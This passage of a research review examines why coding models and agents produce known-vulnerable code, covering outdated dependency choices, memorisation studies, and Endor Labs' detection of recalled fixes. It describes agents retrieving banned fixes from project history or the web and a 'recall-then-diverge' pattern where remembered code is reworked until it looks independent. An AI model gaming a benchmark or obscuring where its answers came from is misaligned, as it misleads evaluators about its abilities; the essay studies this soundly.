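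Some of the cutoff dates are also doubtful, because six of the ten are the models' own answers. Qwen3.5-397B gave January 2026, but its developer released it in mid-February 2026, which would leave very little time for training. If its real cutoff was earlier, the 91% figure is too high.

At least nine of the ten models chose requests 2.31.0, which has a vulnerability that was public before the stated cutoffs of at least eight of them. Version 2.32.0 had already fixed it.

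### How do the models compare with people?

Wang and colleagues do not compare the versions that models choose with those that human developers chose for the same libraries at the same dates, so their study can't show whether models choose worse versions than people do. To make that comparison, researchers could collect requirements files that people wrote shortly before a model's cutoff and count the versions with CVEs that were already public. If the model's rate were similar, it would probably be repeating a common human habit, while a higher rate would point to a problem specific to the model.

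The closest available evidence comes from *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026), which examined 117,062 changes to the lists of libraries in popular GitHub projects. It counted a version as vulnerable only if the flaw was already public when the change was proposed. AI agents chose vulnerable versions in 2.46% of cases (924 of 37,574) and people in 1.64% (659 of 40,110). For 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, a fixed version was already available.

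The agents' rate was about one and a half times the human rate, but the two groups may have been doing different work. The human pull requests added or updated about six libraries each, and the agents' about one. The flaws may also have become public after the agents' training cutoffs.

Both rates are far below the rates Wang and colleagues found, who studied only libraries with recorded CVEs and counted flaws that became public long after a version's release. Agents can also look up versions and see which ones a project already uses.

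In *From Guesswork to Grounded*, Sonatype, a security company that sells version data for coding agents, asked GPT-5 to recommend upgrades for libraries in 856 business applications. Its advice improved their security scores by 120% on average, but always taking the latest release improved them by 267%. About 28% of the versions GPT-5 recommended did not exist.

### What reduces the problem

Wang and colleagues tested three changes to the comment prompt. One told the models to avoid versions with known CVEs, but it hardly helped. The share of answers with a vulnerable version fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 50.5% to 54.8%.

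Giving the models a list of safe library versions worked much better, cutting the share of answers with a vulnerable version from 37–56% to 11–28%. Some vulnerable versions remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release without a CVE, and because the models added libraries that were not on the list. The list came from the same index that the researchers used for scoring, so a real tool with less complete data would probably do worse. Adding excerpts from the libraries' documentation made little difference.

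Replacing a vulnerable version afterwards can be difficult because it may require moving to a new major series, where the first part of the version number changes, and this often breaks existing code. Wang and colleagues found no release without CVEs in the same major series for 95% of the vulnerable versions. Singla and colleagues used a looser test and found a fix within the same series for 58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. They counted any release that fixed the flaw in question, even if it had other CVEs.

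Newer agents avoid much of the problem by looking versions up. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three times each. Opus chose a version that excluded the latest release in 29% of runs, and DeepSeek did so in 39%. Such a version is out of date but doesn't necessarily have a CVE.

Neither Opus nor DeepSeek chose outdated versions of Python or JavaScript packages, for which they mostly used commands that fetch the latest release. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a project's code, has no such command. Both agents chose an outdated version in all 30 of their runs with it, writing version 4 of a common component from memory when version 7 was already out. With Java libraries, Opus checked the public index in 24 of 30 runs and chose an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek checked in only 14 and chose an outdated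 version in 19.

Sharma and colleagues then added a program that blocks outdated versions and tells the agent which version to use. Opus corrected 39 of 42 outdated choices and DeepSeek corrected 52 of 54. In some runs DeepSeek treated the correction as a possible attack, once on the assumption that version 7 did not exist.

The latest release is not always safe either. Sonatype found that GPT-5 recommended version 5.0.1 of the JavaScript library color, a release that attackers had hijacked to steal cryptocurrency. A check that only confirms a version is the latest would accept a hijacked release while it was the newest.

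## Is the model copying vulnerable code it remembers?

Language models sometimes output passages of their training code word for word, flaws included, especially when the prompt contains the text that came just before the passage in the training data. But they also make the same kinds of security mistakes in new programs that have no single original to copy. Studies so far do not show how much copying and these more general mistakes each contribute to the flaws that coding agents reproduce.

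### How researchers measure memorisation

Researchers can't read a model's stored text directly, so they test whether they can get the model to reproduce it, which they call extraction. They give the model the first part of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the rest. They measure both parts in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a common choice is a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, each a few lines of code.

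A model can sometimes continue a passage correctly without having memorized it, because some text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a test in which capable models reproduced text from outside their training data about as often as text from inside it, because they were copying wording already in the prompt. The paper proposes measuring the probability a model assigns to similar text it was not trained on. A training passage then counts as extracted only if its probability is higher than the comparison text would lead us to expect.

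The test can also miss memorised text. A model may need a longer prompt to produce a passage it has memorised, or it may change a variable name, so that an exact comparison misses the copy. Extraction rates are therefore usually minimum estimates.

### What makes code easier to extract

*Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024), an early study of code models, found that larger models reproduce more code. The researchers collected 1,000 Python passages from files with at least five copies on GitHub. They kept only passages that one mid-sized model, CodeGen-2B-Mono, could complete from a 100-token prompt, then prompted a range of models with only 50 tokens. The smallest CodeGen-Mono model, with about 350 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), completed 10% of the passages exactly. The largest, with 16 billion,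 completed 47%.

The researchers chose passages that were likely to be extractable, so the largest model had not necessarily stored 47% of its training data. Repeated training mattered as well as size. CodeGen-Mono models have an extra round of training on Python, and the 16-billion-parameter version without that round completed only 30%.

In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested StarCoder2 and could check their passages against its training data, which its developers had published. The study used 1,000 Java passages that appear in that data more than three times. StarCoder2-15B completed 45.5% of them exactly from a 100-token prompt and 54.9% from a 250-token prompt.

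They then fine-tuned the model by training it further on a smaller collection of 20,000 other Java files. Afterwards, it completed only 23.5% of the original passages when given 250 tokens. Today's leading models are much larger, which tends to increase memorisation, but their developers also train them further after the first stage, which may reduce it, so neither 54.9% nor 23.5% is a good guide to how much they have memorised.

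The fine-tuning files also show the effect of repetition. The table gives the share of passages from those files that the smallest model, StarCoder2-3B, completed from a 100-token prompt.

| Times the passage appears in the new files | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Twice | 6.5% | 23.7% |
| Three times | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| More than three times | 26.3% | 63.1% |

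The middle column shows why a comparison is necessary. The model completed up to a quarter of the passages before it had trained on these files, even though Salerno and colleagues had used a collection with near-copies of its earlier training data removed. Most of those they examined were licences, the standard legal notices that programmers paste into their files. The model had probably seen the same notices elsewhere.

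Program logic, which includes security checks like Starlette's, is harder to extract than licences or data. Given 100 tokens, StarCoder2-15B completed 81% of passages that were mainly data, 76% of licences and 35% of program logic. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that statements such as `if` and `while` were the second most commonly memorised kind of code, at 25.2%, but that models mostly reproduced them inexactly.

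If memory contributes, it should matter most for flaws in widely copied code, such as the helper function that Trellix proposed across GitHub. It is unlikely to explain a mistake that appeared in one little-known project.

Outsiders cannot run these tests properly on most leading models because they do not have the training data. *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026) describes a fallback from earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who count exact copies when the training data is available and otherwise estimate memorisation from statistics such as how predictable the output is to the model that produced it. These estimates are weaker evidence because ordinary code is predictable too.

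### The Copilot study

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested directly whether GitHub Copilot reproduces real vulnerabilities. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and at the time it ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public GitHub code.

The researchers started with Big-Vul, a collection of 4,432 commits that fix vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. They kept fixes that changed a single block of code in a single file, then worked backwards from the newest until they had 153. The CVEs date from 2017 to 2019, so the flaws were public well before Copilot's first release in 2021.

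For each flaw, they took the file as it stood before the fix and deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them. If the flaw was a missing check, they cut the file at the point where the check belonged. They prepared the files in a separate text editor so that Copilot could not see the deleted code, then accepted its first suggestion. One prompt ended like this:

```c
u32 device_idx, target_idx;
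int rc;
if
```

The original programmers checked that a request contained a device index but forgot to check for a target index. Copilot checked for both, as the published fix does. It may have memorized the fix, but the prompt also declares a variable for each index, which is a strong hint to check both.

The researchers first compared the text of each suggestion with the vulnerable and fixed versions. Three graduate students with experience in C or C++ then reviewed the suggestions that matched neither, without knowing which version was vulnerable. A suggestion changed category if at least two of them agreed.

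| | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 35 | 31 | 87 |
| After review | 51 (33.3%) | 39 (25.5%) | 63 (41.2%) |

The reviewers reclassified one suggestion that checked the size of an image. Copilot had left out a line that resets the width and height, so the suggestion did not match the original text, but it called the same function that made the original code vulnerable.

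Results varied by type of flaw. For improper input validation (CWE-20), every Copilot suggestion that matched either the vulnerable or the fixed version had the flaw. For integer overflows and null pointers, Copilot produced roughly three fixed versions for every two vulnerable ones. Asare and colleagues suggest that flaws with simple fixes are easier to avoid, but some of these types had only a few matches.

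Copilot's suggestions also matched the fix more often when the flaw was newer. The share matching the fix rose from 16% for flaws published in 2017 to 41% for those from 2019, while the share matching the vulnerable version hardly changed, from 31% to 34%. This differs somewhat from the researchers' conclusion that Copilot is less likely to write vulnerable code for newer flaws. Only 32 of the flaws date from 2019, so the trend is uncertain.

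The study cannot answer the question in its title, because a human programmer wrote the flaw in every sample. The human failure rate is therefore 100% by design, and Copilot could only match it or do better. The researchers also did not check whether the 63 suggestions in the last column were safe.

Asare and colleagues found "no definitive evidence of memorization" in Copilot's suggestions. Copilot reproduced one of the two historical versions exactly in 66 of 153 cases (43%), which looks like memorisation, but the researchers doubted that it was. GitHub had reported that Copilot copies more than 150 characters of its training code only about 1% of the time, and most of the suggestions in their study were longer than that.

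GitHub's figure is a weak reason to doubt that the model is copying, because it presumably describes ordinary use, in which programmers mostly write new code. Asare and colleagues gave Copilot a public file from its first line up to the flaw, which is very close to an extraction test with a long prompt. Copying should be far more common in such a test.

### How often do models repeat old bugs exactly?

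The closest later study is *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025). It uses nearly the same method on more models, but covers ordinary bugs in Java programs rather than security flaws. Its 546 bugs, all fixed by changing existing lines, come from Defects4J, a collection researchers often use to test tools that find and repair bugs. Guo and colleagues gave each model the code before the faulty line and examined the next line it wrote.

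In one example, a program compares two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, and needs the outline of each. The original programmer mistakenly wrote `p1.getPathIterator(null)` for both, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when it completed the code.

Guo and colleagues compared each line of the completions with the historical bug and the historical fix, without running them. They counted a line as buggy if it was identical to the bug or closer to the bug than to the fix, and put lines that resembled neither version in a separate group. The last column shows how many of the buggy lines were exact copies of the bug.

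| Model | Identical to the bug | Identical to the fix | Closer to the bug | Exact share of buggy lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 152 | 151 | 32 | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 125 | 87 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 59 | 67 | 95 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65 | 76 | 113 | 37% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 42 | 57 | 105 | 29% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 27 | 31 | 88 | 23% |
| CodeGen-350M | 26 | 30 | 119 | 18% |
| Gemma-7B | 18 | 34 | 102 | 15% |

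The paper's abstract reports that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but its detailed results give a lower average of 36.7% across the seven main models (all those above except DeepSeek-R1). Rates for individual models vary very widely.

GPT-4o's results look the most like memorisation. Guo and colleagues found that it matched either the bug or the fix for 55% of the lines with a known bug, but exactly completed only 34% of ordinary lines, which came mostly from the same files. Every other model matched a higher share of the ordinary lines than of the buggy ones, even though a buggy line has two possible matches. Researchers use Defects4J so widely that its bugs and fixes may appear many times in GPT-4o's training data.

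Results from a second set of bugs also suggest that GPT-4o is copying code it remembers. ConDefects contains mistakes that programmers made between October 2021 and September 2023, which were less likely to be in the models' training data. On these, only 21% of GPT-4o's buggy lines (117 of 567) were exact copies, compared with 83% on the first set. Gemma-7B's share rose slightly, from 15% to 19%. If the newer bugs were harder to match exactly, Gemma-7B's share should have fallen too. However, the two sets contain different code, so this is not a controlled comparison.

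If GPT-4o had not memorised the newer bugs, then the 21% of its buggy lines that matched a historical bug did so by coincidence. That is plausible because single lines are often short and have only a few natural forms. An exact match on one line is therefore weak evidence of copying.

### Insecure habits in unrelated programs

A model can also repeat a type of flaw without copying any particular piece of code. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) at the Technion in Israel tested whether they could predict an application's flaws by knowing which model wrote it and which features a visitor can see. They studied six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

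The researchers asked each model to build web applications in five categories, such as online shops and blogs, and wrote each request in five different ways. They then scanned the code for vulnerabilities with two automatic tools, CodeQL and Semgrep. They used the results to make a lookup table for each model, called a Feature-Security Table (FSTab), which lists the flaws that tend to accompany each visible feature. In Claude Opus 4.5's table, for example, login forms are associated with predictable "random" numbers, and checkout pages with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query.

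The tables worked well on applications the researchers had not used to make them. With CodeQL, they predicted at least one of the scanner's findings in 69% of applications, compared with 10% for the same number of random guesses. With Semgrep, the figures were 73% and 20%. The tables also remained useful for a category of application the researchers had left out when making them. GPT-5.2's table predicted at least one finding in 81% to 85% of those applications, slightly fewer than before.

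Some flaws also reappeared when the researchers reworded the request. Scores for this recurrence ranged from 12% for Grok to 36% for Composer, so the wording still made a considerable difference.

The insecure habits are partly specific to each model. When the researchers used another model's table, the share of Semgrep's findings that it predicted fell by 16 percentage points on average. But that table still predicted about three quarters as many findings as the model's own, so the models share many insecure habits.

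Kordonsky and colleagues argue that the models have general coding habits, and that memorised prompts could not easily produce this pattern, because flaws recurred more across categories (average score 54%) than within them (36%). Their prediction results don't show the same advantage. The tables usually did slightly worse on categories they had left out. The safer conclusion is that the habits carry over to other kinds of application.

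This is good evidence of habits, but it does not concern known vulnerabilities, because the scanners identify general types of flaw rather than particular CVEs. Some of their findings are also false alarms. In a manual check, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were real insecure patterns. A habit may itself come from memory, since a model that always writes the same insecure login code may have memorised it from a popular tutorial.

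### Why matching text cannot settle the question

If an agent is copying remembered code rather than writing flaws out of habit, it should reproduce long stretches of the original. It should do so more often when the surrounding code is also from the original, and when the flawed passage appears many times in the training data. It should rarely reproduce a flaw from code published after its training.

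If the model writes the flaw out of habit, the flaw should still appear when the names, the project and the wording of the request change. It should be about as common for code published after training as for similar code published before. How often it appears should depend on how common the insecure pattern is in general, not on how many copies of one particular file exist.

The Copilot results and GPT-4o's results on Defects4J fit copying fairly well, while FSTab's results fit habit. The SusVibes agents worked under conditions somewhere in between. They could see the rest of the original project, which could prompt a memory, but they were given a newly written request and had to rebuild a whole feature instead of continuing a file from the point of the flaw.

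Suppose an agent rebuilds Starlette's file server and writes this invented version of the check:

```python
shared = os.path.commonprefix([str(root), str(target)])
if shared != str(root):
    raise HTTPException(status_code=404)
```

The agent's code has the same flaw as Starlette's, but differs in its variable names, the order of the paths and the response to a bad request. A search for matching text would find little beyond the name of the function. The agent would have produced the same three lines whether it adapted Starlette's code from memory or chose `commonprefix` because of its name, as human programmers have done.

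A looser comparison that ignores variable names would catch more rewritten copies, but it would also catch a lot of ordinary code. Asare and colleagues cite an experiment by Ciniselli and colleagues, who trained their own model so they could search its training data. About 10% of the model's short predictions were exact copies of training code. The figure rose to about 80% when the researchers allowed for changed names and types, so a match of that kind is weak evidence of where a particular line came from.

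A model can also draw on several sources at once. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes earlier research on "mosaic memory", in which models piece together information from overlapping fragments of text. A flawed file server written by a model might combine parts of Starlette, a tutorial and another project's helper function without closely matching any of them.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter definition, counterfactual memorisation, which does not depend on comparing text. Researchers compare how well models predict a passage when their training data includes it and when it does not. The same test would work for a flaw. If models trained without Starlette's old code wrote the `commonprefix` check just as often as models trained with it, memory of that code would not be the cause. For the leading models, only the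 developers have the data and computing power to run this test.

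## What happens when the model remembers the fix?

Models have probably trained on both the flawed code and its published fixes, so a model may write secure code from memory without noticing any risk. The evidence that models recall fixes is more direct than the evidence that they copy old flaws, because some solutions contain details that an agent could hardly have found outside its training data.

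Most of this evidence comes from Endor Labs, whose leaderboard excludes fixes that agents copied or remembered. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports a June audit that confirmed 182 such cases. In 137 of them (75%), the model had reproduced the fix from memory. In the rest, the agent had retrieved it from the project's history, the web or a repaired copy on the same machine. The post's counts for individual models add up to 202, so the total is not exact.

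### What a remembered fix looks like

One task comes from plone.namedfile, which handles files for Plone, a system for running websites. The published fix controls which file types a browser may display and which it must download. One agent's solution had the same imports and similar rules, and repeated a comment from the fix about which types "must always be downloaded, for security reasons". The task description contained none of this. A programmer who hadn't seen the fix might well restrict the same file types, but would be unlikely to explain it in the same words.

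Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, gives more examples, all from Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code:

- For the encryption library python-rsa, the model's code cited CVE-2020-13757 in a comment. That number appears nowhere in the task description or the codebase.
- For the numerical library numpy, 34 lines matched the published fix character for character, although the agent had read only one file.
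- For Jinja, the template library, the code included notes on what had changed in releases 3.1.3 and 3.1.4.

Compagna (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5, take two* that when Endor ran Fable 5 in Cursor, the model even repeated a typo from an original fix.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports similar signs that models remember fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on past changes to Python projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the new lines of a fix to Django's login code after seeing part of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that a fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce a change to Django's username check, including the line numbers.

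Those tasks are not specifically about security, and GPT-5 was used to elicit fixes the models remembered. The results show that the models had stored some published fixes, but not how often they use those fixes when writing code.

### Tests that act as traps

The test for Jinja's flaw CVE-2024-22195 is too strict to measure security well, since it rejected a secure solution over the wording of its error message. But it is useful for detecting memorization. An agent that passes has probably seen the original fix, because it is unlikely to choose the same wording by chance.

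Endor excludes the 21 tasks with overly strict tests from its scores but still runs them as traps. When an agent passes one, Endor inspects its work more closely. Five of the fixes that Fable 5 recalled while running in Claude Code were for these tasks.

OpenAI saw the same effect when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django may have added this parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2. Overly narrow tests can therefore reject good solutions while giving an advantage to models that remember the original fix.

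An agent could also pass a trap task without remembering anything if the project's visible tests contained the expected error message. GPT-5.6 Sol learned the right error messages by reading the visible tests in a Django task that was not a trap.

The security tests that Zhao and colleagues rewrote are fairer because secure solutions can pass even if their wording differs from the original fix. A pass therefore no longer suggests that the agent remembered the fix.

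### How Endor identifies recalled fixes

Compagna (2026), in *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol*, gives the fullest account of the method. Software flags a solution for any of four reasons:

- The agent's log shows that it looked for an existing fix.
- The code is at least 90% similar to the published fix, or its overlap with the security part of the fix is at least 70%.
- The code has other signs of memory, such as the same comments or a CVE number from the fix.
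- The solution passes a trap test.

A language model then reviews the agent's work step by step. It checks whether the agent could have worked out the suspicious parts from the task and the codebase, and gives a verdict and a confidence level. Endor removes only confirmed cases from its scores.

Comparing only the finished code with the fix can miss cases where the model remembered it. Endor discovered this through a trap test for aiohttp, a Python networking library. The test requires a very specific error message. An agent writes remembered code early on and then changes it, so the final version looks independent. Compagna calls this pattern "recall-then-diverge" in *Best in Class, Novel in Method*, according to a summary on the website Plushcap. The agent is not necessarily trying to hide anything, since programmers routinely rewrite their first drafts.

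Endor now checks the agent's edits as well as the finished code. It measures how closely the edits resemble the fix, how suddenly the resemblance appears, and whether the agent wrote distinctive text before it could have seen that text. After this change, Endor removed four Claude Opus 5 solutions that had been the only secure ones for their tasks. Fable 5's secure pass rate in Cursor fell from 29.1% to 25.7%.

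### Which models recall fixes most often?

The table shows Endor's results for 200 tasks per run, including the traps. The Sonnet 5 figures come from *Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code* (Compagna, 2026), and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026).

| Model and harness | Confirmed copied or recalled fixes | Recalled from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 38 | 33 |
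| Claude Fable 5, Cursor | 29 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 38 | most |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows date from before Endor described recall-then-diverge, so their counts may be too low. Endor's September post lists 40 cases for Fable 5 in Claude Code instead of 38. Twelve of Fable 5.1's 17 cases followed the recall-then-diverge pattern.

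Sonnet 5 recalled far fewer fixes than Fable 5 in the same harness. Larger models tend to memorise more code, and Sonnet 5 is Anthropic's mid-tier model, so its size may be part of the reason.

Compagna concludes that OpenAI's models in Codex have recalled fixes less often than Anthropic's in Claude Code. Codex restricts the files and commands an agent can use. This makes it harder to retrieve a fix but cannot remove one from the model's memory, and OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-5.2 had memorised some fixes. A low count of recalled fixes may therefore mean that a model rarely uses the fixes it has memorised in these tasks, or that it rewrites them too thoroughly for Endor to notice.

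### How much does recall raise the scores?

In the June audit, Claude Opus 4.8's secure pass rate in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. Recalled fixes explain only part of this fall, because Endor also removed retrieved fixes and changed its scoring. Endor had previously counted failed tests without checking which ones they were, and so had accepted a solution for the image library Pillow that failed its only security test.

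The new scoring also corrected mistakes that had made scores too low. GPT-5.4's secure pass rate in Codex rose from 17.3% to 21.8% in the same audit.

For three later runs in Claude Code, Compagna gives scores with and without recalled fixes. The last column gives the difference as a number of solutions, out of the 179 tasks Endor scores.

| Model | Secure pass rate, recalled fixes included | Recalled fixes counted as failures | Secure solutions removed |
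|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 31.8% | 19.6% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% | 7 |

Opus 5 has the highest secure pass rate if recalled fixes count, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if they do not. Compagna writes that Fable 5.1 "keeps its lead" after the correction, but this is true only of its functional pass rate.

As with copied fixes, counting every recalled fix as a failure probably understates what a model can do. If the working solutions that Endor removed are left out of the calculation altogether, Opus 5 has 58 secure solutions in 146 tasks and Fable 5.1 has 67 in 167, which is 40% for both. This comparison isn't perfect either, since the tasks with recalled fixes may have been easier or harder than the rest.

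Recalled code was usually secure. Endor judged 33 of Opus 5's working solutions to be recalled and removed them. Of these, 25 (76%) had passed the security tests, compared with 44% of the model's other working solutions. Part of this difference arises because Endor's method looks for code that resembles the fix. In the eight that failed, the model may have remembered only part of the fix or changed an important detail.

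Models can also do well without any detected recall. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that Endor found no recalled fixes to remove from GPT-6 Astra's score, and that 41.5% of the model's working code was secure, almost the same as Fable 5.1's 42.9%.

### Is remembering a fix cheating?

Endor treats recall as cheating in this benchmark because the benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can reason from the code in front of it. In its prompt, Endor tells agents to base their solutions entirely on their own reasoning and bans any method of recovering an existing fix. Compagna accepts that recall is normal in everyday programming, where human developers also use what they remember.

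This is a good reason to report scores without recalled fixes, but a weaker reason to call recall cheating. An agent that looks up a forbidden answer disobeys its prompt, but a model that recalls a fix may have no reliable way to tell whether the code comes from memory or from reasoning. Even Compagna writes in the post on Fable 5 that no prompt instruction can prevent recall, so it is odd to treat recall as breaking a rule.

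The right score depends on what people want to know. Someone who asks an agent to rebuild a well-known component benefits as much from a remembered fix as from a new one. A new application usually has no published fix for the model to remember, so the score that excludes remembered fixes is more relevant there. In September, Endor began presenting both scores, which is more useful than choosing one.

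A remembered fix may also be out of date. The encryption library jwcrypto had a flaw that let a small compressed message expand until it overwhelmed the program. Its maintainers first limited the compressed size, and when that proved inadequate, they also limited the expanded size. Fable 5 wrote only the first limit. Compagna leans towards thinking that the model worked out that limit for itself, partly because it considered how far compressed data can expand. A model that had memorised the first fix would have repeated the same weakness.

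### How reliable is the detection?

Identical code can be innocent. In the July run, GPT-5.6 Sol's solution for django-rest-registration, which handles user accounts, matched the published fix exactly. It was only two lines long:

```python
self._salt = self._calculate_salt(data)
self._signer = Signer(salt=self._salt)
```

The task description asked the agent to set `_salt` and `_signer`, and the existing code determined almost everything else. The reviewing model therefore concluded that the agent had written the lines independently. It also cleared the other six solutions that the software had flagged in that run.

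Some of those decisions were less certain. For Django's password check, GPT-5.6 Sol's code contained five of the seven lines in the security part of the fix. The reviewing model judged the solution independent with medium confidence, because the defence against timing attacks has few sensible forms and GPT-5.6 Sol explained it in its own words. However, different wording is weak evidence of independence, since a model can paraphrase an idea it remembers. Endor originally reported no confirmed cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by September it listed one.

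If a model remembers a fix but writes it differently from the start, there may be no sign of this in the finished code or the edits. A solution for Wagtail, a website management system, shows how difficult such cases are. Wagtail's form builder displays help text that editors write. The secure version escapes this text so that browsers don't treat it as HTML, unless the site's owner has chosen to allow HTML.

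In Cursor, Fable 5 escaped the text, and Endor accepted the solution as genuine. But the agent had searched the project for `HELP_TEXT_ALLOW_HTML`, which looks like the name of the setting that allows HTML. If the published fix introduced that setting and the agent had not seen the name elsewhere, the search would suggest the model remembered the fix. Compagna does not say where the name came from.

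Endor's posts don't report how often the reviewing model wrongly flags recall or misses it. The clearest cases, such as a CVE number that appears nowhere in the task, are strong evidence of recall, but the total counts depend much more on the reviewer's judgement.

### Why does a model recall one fix and rebuild another flaw?

A model can remember the fix for one flaw and still reproduce another of about the same age. In one Claude Code run, Fable 5 recalled the fix for CVE-2020-13757 in python-rsa but reproduced CVE-2020-15118 in Wagtail by copying the help text into the page without escaping it. Both flaws have CVE numbers from 2020, years before Anthropic released the model.

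The publication date therefore can't explain the difference. The python-rsa fix may appear more often in the training data than the Wagtail fix, but Endor has not checked this.

The same model's results can also vary with the circumstances of the run. Fable 5 secured the Wagtail form in Cursor but not in Claude Code. If it remembered the fix in Cursor, that memory did not help it in Claude Code. Reproducing a flaw therefore doesn't prove that a model has no memory of the fix.

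A model can also remember one fix and fail to apply the same idea elsewhere. In Claude Code, Fable 5 recalled the fix for CVE-2024-22195, a Jinja flaw that let attackers add their own attributes to a web page. But it reproduced the Wagtail flaw, which also let people insert markup into a page through untrusted text.

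## Why does training on reports of a flaw not stop a model from writing it?

A language model learns to write code mainly by predicting what comes next in existing files, and many of those files contain flaws that someone has since fixed. Advisories add descriptions of the flaws to the training data but do not remove the flawed files. Later training often rewards code that passes functional tests, and flawed code can pass them.

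Researchers have shown that training data contains old, vulnerable code and that functional tests miss many flaws. But how much each contributes to the flaws models write is mostly conjecture, because measuring it would require training otherwise identical models on different data.

### Models learn which code is likely

In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model to make the actual next token more likely. It does this whether or not the code in the passage is secure. If most versions of a function in the training data have a flaw, the model will tend to write the flawed version unless something in the prompt points to the secure one.

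Suppose the training data contains 1,000 copies of a function, 900 vulnerable and 100 fixed, and the model writes each version in proportion to how often it appears in that data. Suppose also that a security cue, such as a comment about untrusted input, accompanies 30% of the fixed copies and 2% of the vulnerable ones.

| | All copies | Copies with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 30 |
| Vulnerable | 900 | 18 |
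| Share fixed | 10% | 62.5% |

The same model, with the same training, writes the fix 10% of the time when given an ordinary request and 62.5% of the time (30 out of 48) when the request includes the cue.

Adding 50 advisories to this training data would not change the number of vulnerable copies (900) or fixed copies (100). The advisories would help only if the model connected them with the request. The cue also helps less when fixed copies are rarer. With 990 vulnerable copies and 10 fixed ones, it would raise the share of fixed code from 1% to only 13%.

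Many tools make a model favour its most likely output, which strengthens the majority's effect. A tool that always chose the likelier version would write the fix every time the request included the cue and never for the ordinary request. Real models combine patterns from many sources rather than choosing between two stored versions, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

### How much old code is in the training data?

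In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked for outdated files in The Stack v2, the public collection of code used to train StarCoder2. They compared the collection with World of Code, which archives the histories of most public software projects, to see what happened to each file later.

The most heavily filtered edition of The Stack v2 contains about 87 million file versions. Based on a sample, about 10% of them have a newer version, and about 14% of those updates were bug fixes. The researchers counted an update as a fix if its commit message contained a word such as "fix" or "error". When they checked 20 of these commits by hand, three were not clearly fixes.

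They then searched the whole edition for known vulnerabilities and found 19,944 file versions that were later changed by commits whose messages named a CVE. These commits named 6,947 different CVEs. Many of the newer versions had been available for years, since the median update was from June 2020 and the collection dates from 2024.

This is good evidence that training data contains code with known vulnerabilities, but 19,944 file versions are only about 0.02% of the edition. The true number could be higher, because many fixes don't mention a CVE, or lower, because a commit that names a CVE may also change files that never had the flaw.

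The study also does not report how many copies in the collection have each flaw fixed, so it cannot show whether vulnerable copies outnumber fixed ones. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of how these files affect the code that models write.

### A vulnerable file server copied since 2010

Akhoundali and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, followed a single vulnerable pattern from its early copies on the web to the output of chatbots. Like Starlette's StaticFiles, the code serves files from a folder, but it is written in JavaScript and has no check at all. These two lines contain the flaw:

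```javascript
const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
```

The second line joins the site's folder to whatever path the visitor requested. If that path contains enough `..` steps, the result points to a file outside the folder, such as `/etc/passwd`.

The oldest copy the researchers found was posted in 2010 on GitHub's service for sharing short pieces of code. The pattern later appeared in Mozilla's documentation for programmers, in several courses and on Stack Overflow, where one page containing it has more than 758,000 views.

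To count the projects that used the pattern, the researchers searched GitHub for files with the same keywords, then ran the likely matches and attacked them automatically. The attack worked on 1,756 projects. The real number is probably higher, since GitHub limits search results and many programs would not run automatically. The researchers sent full reports to 464 projects, but only 63 fixed the flaw. Future models can still be trained on the remaining copies.

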